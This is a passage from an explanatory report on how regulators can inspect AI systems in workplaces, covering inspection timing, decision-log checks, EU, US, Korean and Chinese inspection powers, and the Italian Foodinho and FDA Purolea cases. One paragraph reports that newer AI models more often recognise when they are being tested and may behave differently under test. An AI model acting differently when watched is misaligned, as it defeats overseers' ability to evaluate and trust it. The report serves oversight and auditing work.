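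Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among roughly 245,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very small. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. The improvement did not last beyond the inspection. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers don't yet know which changes in behaviour lowered mortality.

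Staff evidently work differently when observed, even without warning. Mortality was lower on average over the whole inspection week, so staff may not return to their usual habits even if inspectors stay a few extra days. A longer visit lets an inspector read more records and interview more people, but the inspector might still not see ordinary practice.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether inspectors find more problems when they arrive unannounced. The researchers led 23 Danish hospitals to expect an inspection on a certain date, then sent the inspectors to 12 of them about three months early. The inspectors judged about 96% of items to be fully in order in both groups, and chance could easily explain the small difference. But the inspection results stayed unpublished and had no effect on accreditation, so the hospitals had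 little reason to prepare for the announced visits. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a regulator that can impose fines.

Australia takes a middle course and requires short-notice assessments for all hospitals. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* gives 48 hours as an example of short notice. In that time Tilbrook could reset its cut-off score, brief its managers and delete any awkward records the vendor hadn't copied, but it could not easily carry out 200 hours of overdue reviews. With the 90 days that the FDIC gives banks, it could run an entire hiring round properly. Notice does more harm when inspectors plan to watch people work than when they want records from before the notice.

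### Demonstrations and test questions

Tilbrook can most easily offer an inspector a demonstration, in which an experienced manager opens some sample applications, reads the answers carefully and overrules a score or two. Even if the demonstration is honest, the inspector learns nothing from it about what happened in March. Watching the manager work through twenty live applications has the same weakness, but the inspector can time each one and compare those times with the speeds recorded in the log.

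Typing invented applications into the tool can also mislead inspectors, because software may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model may behave differently without anyone having programmed it to. In autumn 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and OpenAI each reported that newer models more often showed signs of recognizing a test. Their evidence concerns general-purpose models, so it doesn't establish that any hiring tool treats fictional applicants better than real ones. A simple scoring formula can't recognize a test, but a tool built on a general-purpose model might, especially if the applicants' names and employers are obviously made up.

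Invented applications are still the best way to change one detail, such as a name, while keeping everything else the same. Inspectors can make them harder to recognize by basing them on real applications and, where the law allows, submitting the invented versions through the ordinary web page weeks before the visit. A failed test is stronger evidence than a pass, because recognizing a test is more likely to hide a fault than to create one.

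### Records of ordinary decisions

A log of past decisions avoids most of these difficulties. Like the satellite's readings on unmonitored days, it covers a period when nobody was performing for an inspector. Its inputs come from real applicants, including unusual ones whom an official wouldn't think to invent. But the inspector has to establish that the log is complete and that it matches both the running system and what people actually did. At Tilbrook the checks might go like this:

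1. Ask each manager in private how they handle red scores, how long a review takes and when they last overruled the tool.
2. Export the log from the live system, draw past decisions from it at random and compare them with the managers' accounts.
3. Run the logged applications through the current version again. If the scores differ, find out whether someone has changed the version, the settings or the log itself.
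4. Compare the number of logged decisions with a count that exists for another purpose, such as the vendor's invoices or the rejection emails on Tilbrook's mail server.

For the third check, the inspector should run each application several times, because a tool that uses a language model may score the same application slightly differently each time. Small differences in both directions mean little, but if most of the scores have moved the same way, something has probably changed.

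The fourth check matters because missing records can mislead as much as false ones. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a way to detect whether local governments skip air monitoring when they expect pollution to rise. It infers those expectations from the governments' own pollution alerts. A preliminary EPA analysis in 2022, described by the inspector general, found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitoring sites were missing a larger share of readings on high-pollution days than on other days. An inspector can look for the same pattern in a decision log. The firm should explain a gap on a day when its mail server sent 6,000 rejections, whereas a gap on a day with little activity may be a technical fault.

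Even a complete log covers only what passed through the tool, so it misses anything managers did in a public chatbot. The version number may stay the same when the vendor rewrites its instructions to the underlying model. A recorded "reason for rejection" may be a default the software fills in, or text that a language model generated after the score without describing how the score was produced.

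Firms may also learn which measurements inspectors rely on. The inspector general describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes and allegedly used them to adjust its emissions. Managers can just as easily pad their recorded review times, so inspectors should vary their checks and ask managers what was in a few of the applications they rejected. Those applications would have to be from the past day or two, because even a conscientious manager will have forgotten older ones.

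## What the law lets inspectors enter, see and copy

An inspector needs legal powers to export a decision log, time how long a manager spends at the screen or question a colleague in private. These powers depend on the country, on who built the tool and, in the European Union, on when the vendor first sold it.

### National authorities in the EU

The EU's AI Act leaves most enforcement to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products, including AI systems, meet the rules. Their basic powers come from Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, a general law on product checks. Every member state must give its authorities the power to inspect without notice, enter any premises a firm uses for business, and demand documents and data wherever the firm stores them (consolidated text, European Union, 2024). Officials may copy what they receive. They may also acquire a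 product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it.

That regulation covers products and "economic operators", mainly the firms that make or sell them. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the AI Act's provision on inspections as it has stood since July 2026, extends "products" to include AI systems and "economic operators" to include deployers. An authority can therefore send an inspector to Tilbrook as well as to its vendor.

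These powers help most with the first question, whether a firm uses AI at all. Authorities can demand information about a product's supply chain and distribution network, so they could ask the vendor for a list of its customers. Tilbrook would be on that list even if its managers believed they used no automated decisions. The list wouldn't reveal managers' use of public chatbots.

To answer the second question, about the version and its settings, an inspector can demand technical data and look at the live system. But the power to demand data covers only a product's compliance and technical aspects, and Tilbrook might object that its own cut-off score falls under neither. The power to enter premises is broader, because officials may use it to identify any non-compliance and obtain evidence.

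Human review is harder to check because Article 14's list of minimum powers does not expressly include questioning staff. Member states can add that power, but where they haven't, an inspector may have to judge the managers' work from records alone. On the fourth question, the system's results, the inspector can obtain the scores but not data on applicants' sex or ethnicity that Tilbrook never collected.

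Member states also decide whether an authority can use these powers directly or must first apply to a court. An unannounced visit might therefore need a judge's approval in one country but not in another.

### Documentation, training data and source code

Article 74 adds powers over providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, managing workers and assessing people's credit. Providers must give authorities full access to their documentation and to the data they used to train and test the system, where relevant and necessary. An inspector could use the training data to check, for example, whether a tool misreads foreign qualifications because it was trained on very few of them, but the data would not show what Tilbrook's managers do with the scores.

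Authorities can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have not settled the matter. This restriction matters less for a visit to an employer than it may appear, because the source code might not contain the numerical weights, learned from data, that largely determine a trained model's behaviour, or Tilbrook's cut-off, which is a setting in its account.

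Authorities may also inspect remotely "as appropriate". Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, note that the Act doesn't define remote inspection, though it seems to mean that officials need not be in the same country as the firm. They also criticize the lack of examples of when access to data is "relevant" or "necessary". A firm that wants to delay an inspection can dispute what these terms mean until authorities or courts settle them.

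A bank may face inspections from two authorities. Its financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for AI directly connected with financial services, such as credit scoring. On the narrower reading of this rule that Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou discuss, a different authority would examine the bank's hiring tool.

### The AI Office's stronger powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more explicit powers under Article 75a of the AI Act, added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records and data, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They can also seal rooms and records during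 an inspection, order a firm to explain its AI system or preserve data, and appoint outside experts. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in a draft of the amendments to those in competition law, under which the Commission searches companies for evidence of cartels.

These powers would let an inspector investigate all four questions at Tilbrook, but the AI Office does not supervise ordinary employers. It covers systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or corporate group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Even for these systems, it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

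| Who uses what | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Tilbrook uses a vendor's tool built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Tilbrook uses a tool from the company that developed the model | AI Office | National authority |
| That company screens its own applicants with the tool | AI Office | AI Office |
| Tilbrook uses a tool built into a very large online platform | AI Office | National authority |

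Exceptions for model developers' own systems include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and some financial services. National authorities supervise those instead, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A firm's own role can also change under Article 25 of the Act. For example, an employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may become a provider, which has more duties.

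If national law requires a judge to authorize entry, the AI Office must apply for authorization. It may also apply as a precaution in other cases. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. To judge whether they are excessive, the judge can ask why the Office suspects a violation and how serious the suspected violation is, but can't demand the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

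A firm can decline a "simple request" for information, though the Office can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Office issues a formal decision, it can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the firm's average daily income or worldwide turnover until the firm complies. For a company with annual turnover of €365 million, that is up to €50,000 a day.

The Office can also recover the full cost of enforcement when it finds non-compliance, and member states may give their own authorities the same right. Recovering costs would probably add little deterrence. In the earlier inspection game, it would reduce the violation rate only from 10% to about 9.5%, because the regulator would still pay for every visit that found nothing. Publicity may deter more, given the evidence from OSHA's press releases. The Office must publish its decisions on violations, including the firm's name and any penalty.

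### When deployers' duties begin

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office its powers but postponed most of the duties that an inspector would check at an employer. The duties for high-risk hiring tools were due to begin in August 2026 and now begin in December 2027.

| Date | What applies to deployers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including most uses of AI to infer emotions at work; a duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendments softened |
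| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example disclosing deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on using AI to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, managing workers and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that the delay for high-risk systems did not affect the transparency duties that start in August 2026. But the delay does cover the duties most relevant to Tilbrook, which are in Article 26 of the AI Act. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. An inspector who visits before December 2027 can't cite Tilbrook under the Act for failing to do these things.

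Many tools will stay exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendments, one lawful sale before the deadline exempts later copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. Tilbrook could therefore buy an unchanged older tool in 2029 and still have no duties under Article 26. Deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

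The version history therefore matters even before an inspector examines any decisions. If the vendor releases version 4.0 in 2028, the inspector must establish whether it is a significant design change or a minor update. A vendor that wants to keep its customers exempt has a reason to call every update minor.

The amendments also moved machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. An inspector checking an AI safety system on a factory press will mainly enforce those rules.

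### Data-protection and labour inspectors

For hiring and lending, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives inspectors better access now. Article 58 lets data-protection authorities audit firms, order them to provide information, and obtain all the personal data and information the authorities need. They can also access premises and data-processing equipment. These powers cover both the firm that decides how to use the data and any "processor" that handles the data for it, often the vendor.

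A data-protection inspector could therefore demand Tilbrook's entire log, see the settings on the live system and compare the results with applications. The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so whether managers really review the red scores is already a legal question. A firm that refuses access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is the same for the most serious privacy violations, so a firm can't count on a lower fine by hiding the evidence.

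Inspectors' right to enter also depends on national procedure. In France, a firm may object to a visit by CNIL, which must then get a judge's authorization. CNIL can get it beforehand if the case is urgent or serious, or if the firm might destroy documents. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it helps an inspector examine a hiring tool but not software that controls a factory's furnace.

Evidence of discrimination may never have been collected, or may have been deleted. Under the 2026 amendments, a body that enforces equality law can obtain records required by the AI Act through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the provider or the deployer. Deployers may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But that provision does not require them to test for bias, and they must delete the data once they have corrected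 it. An inspector might then find a report that the bias was corrected but no data to check it against.

Labour inspectors can often question staff, a power that Article 14 does not grant. The International Labour Organization's Convention 81 requires countries that ratify it to let inspectors enter workplaces without notice and question employers and staff, alone or in front of witnesses. Because the convention covers working conditions, it suits the algorithmic management of Tilbrook's drivers better than the screening of applicants, who don't yet work there.

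### Warrants and special regimes in the United States

In 1975 an OSHA inspector tried to enter the working area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches covers business premises, so OSHA needs a warrant if an employer doesn't consent.

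The warrant is easier to get than one for a criminal search. OSHA can get it by presenting evidence of a specific violation or by showing that it chose the workplace under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A lottery like OSHA's meets the second condition well, so random selection could give an AI inspector legal grounds for a visit even where no applicant has complained. It could also provide a way to measure the effects of inspections.

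Officials can often obtain records without entering. In *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984), the Supreme Court held that labour officials could subpoena a motel's wage records without a warrant, because the motel could contest the subpoena in court before facing a penalty. An agency with subpoena power over Tilbrook could probably get its log this way, but inspectors would need consent or a warrant to watch a manager work through twenty applications.

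Banks and drug makers are subject to much closer inspection. Federal law lets examiners review all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can also examine services that a vendor performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises, so a bank can't keep examiners from its credit software by moving it to a vendor's servers.

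Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration can enter a factory that makes prescription drugs and examine its records, processes and controls. They may not examine financial data, prices, or most sales, personnel and research data. If a manufacturer delays or refuses an inspection, the law treats its drugs as adulterated and therefore illegal to sell, which is a stronger reason to cooperate than most fines. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a firm from using a tool until inspectors could examine it.

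The United States has no general inspection regime for AI. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognized only four: liquor, firearms, mining and vehicle junkyards. It refused to add hotels, so an ordinary employer with an AI hiring tool would be very unlikely to count as closely regulated.

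Existing agencies can examine AI only as part of their own work. OSHA could ask whether scheduling software creates a safety hazard. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, can examine and copy evidence relevant to a formal charge. But charges usually come from individuals, who may not know that software scored them. Some states and cities have added their own duties, such as those in New York City's law on hiring tools, but these don't create a national power of inspection.

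### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It lets the science ministry demand materials or send officials to a company's offices to examine records and facilities when the ministry suspects certain violations or receives a complaint. A general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' notice, unless the company might destroy evidence. The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines and said it would investigate only serious cases during that time.

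Even after the grace period, the act may not apply to a Korean company like Tilbrook. It imposes duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A company that buys a screening tool for its own hiring appears to be a "user", which does not have those duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €18,000. Tilbrook would save more than that each year by skipping reviews, so the fine alone would not deter it even if inspectors caught every violation.

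China has separate rules for different technologies. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms let the internet regulator and other agencies inspect providers, which must keep logs and supply technical help and data. The provisions also cover software that delivery platforms use to assign work. The regulator's campaign on algorithms that year included on-site checks of large platforms. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, but exclude organizations that don't offer the service to the public. Both sets of rules therefore suit inspections of online services much better than checks on how an ordinary employer uses AI internally.

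### Vendors, missing logs and secrets

If Tilbrook is in Belgium and its vendor is in Ireland, the Belgian authority can ask its Irish counterpart for help. Under the European Union's Regulation 2019/1020, the Irish authority must supply relevant information within 30 days. It may refuse if the request is unjustified or if meeting it would substantially impair its own work. An inspector who wanted both companies inspected unannounced on the same morning would have to arrange the Irish authority's help in advance.

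A vendor outside the EU is harder to reach. European officials can order Tilbrook to produce data stored abroad, but can't enter a foreign data centre on their own authority. From December 2027, foreign providers of high-risk systems covered by the new duties must have a representative in the EU who can supply documents and any logs the provider controls. Foreign law may still prevent disclosure. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

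Contracts can create a similar obstacle within one country. Suppose Tilbrook sees only the red, amber or green result, while the vendor keeps the score, version and input. Article 26 requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Providers have a similar duty with the same limit. The inspector may need to visit both companies to find out who has the records. The GDPR helps if the vendor is a processor, because the contract must then let Tilbrook audit the vendor and get the information needed to prove compliance.

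The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, since the AI Office can impose fines for up to five years after a violation. Tilbrook would run ten hiring rounds in five years, but at any time the minimum would require it to have the log of only about one. The Act's general logging rule does not expressly require a record of how long a manager spent on an application.

Trade secrets rarely justify withholding information from the regulator. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes explaining such a decision would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data-protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The AI Act likewise lets authorities see confidential material but restricts what they disclose.

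Legal privilege, which protects confidential advice between lawyers and clients, is a firmer barrier. If outside lawyers commission a bias audit to advise Tilbrook, the company may be able to withhold the report. In EU competition cases, advice from in-house lawyers isn't protected, and courts may apply the same rule to AI Office inspections. Privilege doesn't normally cover the underlying facts, so an inspector with the log could recalculate the pass rates. Under US law, banks can share privileged material with their supervisor without waiving the privilege against others, which gives them a reason to be more open.

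### The case for limits on entry

Firms object that inspectors with broad powers may search for anything they can find, disrupt work and copy trade secrets. Businesses also have privacy rights in Europe. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that French officials had violated those rights by searching company offices and seizing documents without a judge's approval. Applicants have a privacy interest too, since Tilbrook's log might contain health histories they never agreed to send to a regulator.

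Technology companies including Microsoft and Google raised concerns about trade secrets while the EU was drafting the AI Act, according to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou. Critics also said that the data sets might no longer exist, and that a duty to keep them could conflict with privacy law. Legislators kept the access powers and relied on confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets. But those rules may also prevent journalists and campaigners from learning what inspectors found.

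Regulators reply that a firm with time to prepare can change what they came to see. The US government argued in *Barlow's* that requiring warrants would eliminate surprise. The Supreme Court answered that most businesses would consent, and that officials could get a warrant before the visit without telling the firm. This answer works fairly well for AI if judges act quickly and accept random selection as a reason to inspect.

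Limits on copying need not weaken an inspection much either. An inspector could copy the times, scores and version numbers for all 10,000 applications, leaving out names, and then copy the full text of only the 59 or so chosen for closer reading. Tilbrook would disclose far less personal data, and the inspector could still calculate how quickly managers rejected people.

Delay does more damage, because a firm that can turn inspectors away until a judge approves entry effectively gets advance notice of the visit. An order to preserve the log, served on the firm at the door and on the vendor the same morning, would remove much of the benefit of refusing entry. Article 75a expressly gives the AI Office the power to issue such an order, but the minimum list of powers for the national authorities that would visit Tilbrook does not include it.

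## Inspections that examined AI in use

Italy's data-protection authority has twice inspected Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy. Its inspectors did much of what an inspector would need to do at Tilbrook. They had employees open the live software, took records from it and compared those records with what the company had said.

Foodinho's software scores couriers, gives those with higher scores first choice of shifts, assigns orders and suspends accounts. The score is a weighted average simple enough to work out on a calculator, so it was easier to inspect than a model that learns its own weights. The inspectors still had to establish what the software did, how the company had set it up, what its staff decided for themselves and how couriers fared.

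### One visit, one fine and two courts

The authority first went to Foodinho's offices on 16 and 17 July 2019, on its own initiative. In June 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million, in its first decision about delivery couriers, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). An English summary, Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, lists the violations. Foodinho had not told couriers that software ranked them for shifts, had no adequate way for them to have a human reconsider an automated decision, and had never formally assessed the system's risks. The authority ordered it to correct these violations, to check regularly that its algorithms were accurate, and to prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings.

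A Milan court annulled the decision in April 2022, but Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court, so the decision became final more than four years after the visit. For about 17 months the company had a judgment in its favour, which may help explain why it changed so little.

### Six days inside the live system

On 1 October 2022 a Foodinho courier, Sebastian Galassi, had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Two days later the company's system sent a message to his account saying that Foodinho had deactivated the account because he had broken the terms and conditions. The authority opened a new inquiry after newspapers reported the message. It sent a unit of Italy's financial police that specializes in privacy and technology fraud to visit Foodinho on 13 and 14 December 2022 and again on 28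 February and 1 March 2023. After a complaint about the couriers' app, inspectors returned on 26 and 27 July. The authority's second decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes what the inspectors did.

In December a head of operations logged in to the platform in front of the inspectors and opened its live map. The map showed couriers' positions in any city where Glovo operated, although Foodinho manages only the couriers in Italy. Clicking on a courier brought up their phone number and vehicle, and another click brought up their documents and past deliveries. The authority later counted 321 employees and call-centre workers who could open the map.

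Galassi's account appeared as "disabled" for the reason "other", because the list of reasons had no entry for death. Foodinho blamed human error for the message. But an employee had deactivated the account deliberately, to stop anyone else from using it, and the system sent the same standard message whenever an account changed status. In an internal chat, a manager had told the employee to do "as for the others", which suggests the company had handled similar cases the same way. The inspectors found a fault that could affect every courier by following one account through the system.

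At the second visit an operations analyst searched the platform's records for 2022 and found 6,369 deactivated accounts and 53,861 blocked ones. That is about 17 deactivations and 148 blocks a day, at a company with 36,545 active couriers. Deactivation is usually permanent. A courier suspected of fraud, for example, gets an email and has six days to reply, during which the account is suspended. Blocks are temporary and often administrative, so the large number of them isn't evidence of mass dismissals, although couriers can't work while blocked. The system imposes a block automatically when, for instance, a document expires or a courier is holding too much of the company's cash, and an employee lifts it once the courier has dealt with the problem.

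After each pair of visits, Foodinho sent written answers to the questions it had not resolved on site, and the authority checked those answers against the records it had collected.

### The courier's score

Foodinho also disclosed how it calculates its "excellence score". Twice a week, on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., the company releases new shifts, and couriers with higher scores can book first. The score covers the last 28 days on which a courier used the platform and has four parts, each from 0 to 5. Their weights differ from city to city. In Florence they were:

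| Part of the score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Number of orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | Feedback from customers | 33% |
| Peak hours | Time worked in the six busiest hours of the week, usually Saturday and Sunday evenings | 17% |
| Missed shifts | Shifts booked without checking in | 5% |

Suppose a courier gets 4 for deliveries, 3 for customer rating, 1 for peak hours and 5 for missed shifts, having missed none. The score is

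0.45 × 4 + 0.33 × 3 + 0.17 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.21.

If the courier starts working every weekend evening and the peak-hours part rises to 5, the score becomes 3.89. If the courier instead misses so many shifts that the part for attendance drops to 0, the score falls only to 2.96. Being unable to work weekends therefore lowers the score much more than often missing shifts.

The system also rescales each part of the score to run from 0 to 5 within a city. If customer ratings in Florence run from 4 to 5, a courier rated 4.6 gets 5 × (4.6 − 4) / (5 − 4) = 3, and one rated 4.0 gets 0. The gap between the lowest and highest ratings then accounts for 0.33 × 5 = 1.65 points of the final score, even if customers were fairly happy with everyone. A courier's score can also fall just because colleagues improve. The real calculation also rescales the total in the same way and gives recent work more weight,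 which the example leaves out.

Foodinho argued that couriers were free to choose their shifts. The authority checked this against the company's own table of how full each shift was. In Rome and Milan some shifts filled completely every day, so a courier with a low score could find nothing left at those times.

The authority also objected that customers' ratings may reflect how they perceive a courier, and that measures of output can disadvantage people because of age, sex or health. A Palermo court had already ruled in November 2023 that the parts of the score for deliveries, peak hours and missed shifts were discriminatory. The authority based its objections on the design of the score and did not compare the scores of different groups. Of the four questions an inspector has to answer, the inspection therefore used the least data to answer the one about results for people.

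### Where the company's records contradicted it

The inspectors saw on screen that the possible reasons for blocking a courier included "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating". A courier "reassigns" an order by refusing it or giving it up after accepting it. Italian law forbids platforms from excluding couriers or reducing their work for turning down jobs. Foodinho replied that its Spanish parent supplied the same software in every country and that nobody in Italy used those two reasons.

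Foodinho's records contradicted that explanation, though it was plausible because bought-in software often has options that the customer never uses. In a file of past deactivations that the company handed over, its operators had recorded reassignments and bad ratings as reasons. Foodinho also told staff in training slides that a courier who reassigned every order in a shift would lose the guaranteed booking for that shift. It removed both reasons from the system in February 2024. Inspectors could not have refuted the company's explanation from the menu alone, and might never have asked about these reasons if they had read only its written answers.

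The same file recorded numerous account deactivations by workers at Foodinho's outside call centres, although the company had said that these centres only helped couriers to register and gave them live support. Foodinho could not show that it had given the workers proper instructions for deactivating accounts.

Foodinho submitted an expert report to prove that people, not software, decided on deactivations. The inspectors obtained the database query behind it and found that it selected only records with an operator's email address attached, so the sample would have missed any deactivation the system had made by itself. An official who read the report without the query would probably have missed the flaw. Tilbrook could count only the rejections with a manager's name on them and likewise appear to prove that managers handle every rejection.

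The authority's other objection to the report is less convincing. The expert had argued that there were few enough deactivations for people to handle, citing 3,768 between 1 March and 20 December 2022. The inspectors' count for the whole year was almost 40% higher per day, and the authority added the 53,861 blocks to the workload. But deactivations and blocks together come to about 165 a day, and the call centres alone had 256 people with access to the live map, so the workload doesn't rule out careful review.

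The authority never established how many of the 6,369 deactivations lacked a real human decision. Time stamps in a good decision log might have helped to estimate that number. The authority found a violation for some types of deactivation because Foodinho failed to show that its manual checks were meaningful, and because some cases left a person almost nothing to judge. In one category of such cases, the system flagged couriers who had booked two shifts on different days within a second, as evidence that they were using a booking robot.

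### What the app was sending

The July 2023 visits concerned data that left the couriers' phones. App developers often use other companies' code for tasks such as sending messages or reporting crashes, and this code can transmit data about the user. Inspectors examined the systems behind the couriers' app and found that Foodinho sent couriers' details to the outside services Braze, mParticle and Google's Firebase. The authority concluded that the app had also sent couriers' locations to Google Maps and Braze when the couriers were not working. Until 22 August 2023, it did so even when the app was closed.

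Outside researchers may have found the off-duty tracking and the sharing with third parties before the authority did. A group called Reversing.Works posed as a courier, ran the app on a modified version of Android and analysed its network traffic, according to *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights organizations. EDRi credits the group with a crucial role in uncovering both practices. As an advocate, EDRi has an interest in the method's success, and the authority's decision does not name who made the July complaint. But ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, also lists findings from IT experts among the reasons for the investigation.

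Inspectors could not reliably have learned from Foodinho's records what the traffic analysis showed, because the company did not fully know what the built-in code was doing. It discovered that a setting for precise location was permanently on only when it was preparing a technical report for the authority after the July visit. It also found leftover Google code that might still have been sending data.

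Foodinho's representatives also could not explain a value called "rating" that inspectors saw passing between the app and the company's servers. The inspectors found a table of ratings in the database, based on customers' feedback. Foodinho then explained that the table belonged to a business model it did not use in Italy, and that since 2021 the app had given every courier a fixed rating of 4.5. The inspectors requested the value themselves and got 4.5. In this case the live system matched the company's account, but the authority still objected to the company storing a meaningless score about each person.

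The company fixed one smaller problem during the visit. On 26 July the inspectors could not open the privacy notice from the link on the couriers' login page. By the next day the company had repaired the page, which it said had been broken since 20 July. If the inspectors had announced the visit a few days earlier, they might have found a working link.

### After the fines

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million, or about €137 for each active courier. The company could settle by paying half before the appeal deadline. The authority treated the 2021 decision as an aggravating factor because Foodinho had not significantly changed how it handled couriers' data since then. Eurofound (2024), the EU agency that studies working conditions, also lists practices that continued after the first fine.

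Specific deterrence looks weak for Foodinho. The clearest example is facial recognition, which the company used to check that the registered courier was the one working. It had switched the system off in July 2022 because software faults could wrongly block couriers, and inspectors found it disabled when they visited in December. In early February 2023, between the first two pairs of visits, Foodinho began testing it again on 3.28% of active couriers. The share reached 32.61% by mid-March, and by September the company was using the system nationwide. The authority found that this use had no legal basis and banned it. A report based only on the December visit would have correctly recorded that the system was off, but would have been out of date within two months.

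After the visits, Foodinho also stopped some of the data sharing, removed the disputed blocking reasons and the fixed rating, and restricted access to the live map. It made most of these changes after the authority formally listed the suspected violations in October 2023, so the authority's record isn't enough to separate the effect of the visits from that of the formal list. In the inspections of euro-area banks, formal demands and deadlines also seem to have added to the effect of the visits.

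In January 2026, Glovo's general manager for Italy told a Milan court that the company had deleted all data on couriers' shifts, according to LaPresse (2026). Four couriers had brought the case over pay and employment status. The company made the decision to delete the data on 19 May 2025, following instructions from its own privacy officer. Foodinho therefore could not produce the shift and incentive records that the judge had requested.

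This shows a conflict within data-protection law. The inspectors could count a full year of deactivations because Foodinho kept so much data, but the authority then faulted the company for planning to keep much of it for up to ten years. Whether or not that criticism led to the deletion, a regulator that orders a firm to keep less data should first copy or preserve what couriers may need to prove a claim.

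### A drug maker that mentioned its AI agents

Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came across AI during an inspection that was not intended to examine it. They visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. The owner told them that she used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA rules. The agents had written product specifications, procedures and the master records that staff follow to make each product.

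FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April, cites the failure to review these documents as a violation. The rule requires a drug maker's quality unit to approve or reject specifications and procedures, whoever wrote them. Investigators also found that the firm had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that it reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she hadn't known validation was required because the AI agent had never told her.

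The letter would have been damning even if the owner had said nothing about AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm released batches without testing them for microbes and did not adequately test ingredients at risk of dangerous contamination. Its quality unit had not reviewed batch records before releasing products. The firm claimed on its labels that its products relieved shingles and genital herpes, but it had no approved drugs for either condition. The missing validation would also have been a violation, whatever reason the owner gave.

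Without the owner's statement, the investigators might have missed the cause, because Purolea would have looked like a small firm that didn't know the rules. The FDA learned from the statement that an AI agent had failed to mention a basic legal duty, an error that other drug makers may have relied on as well. The published letter blacks out what appears to be the agent's name, so those firms can't tell from it whether they use the same one.

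Not mentioning the AI would have protected a tidier firm much better. Suppose an AI agent writes correct, well-organized procedures that nobody at the factory reads, but the factory floor is clean and the tests are up to date. An inspector who doesn't know about the AI might take the paperwork as evidence of a competent quality unit. The best check would be to ask whoever signed a procedure why it sets a particular limit, and then watch whether staff follow the procedure. That would expose a lack of review even if the inspector never learned that an AI wrote it.

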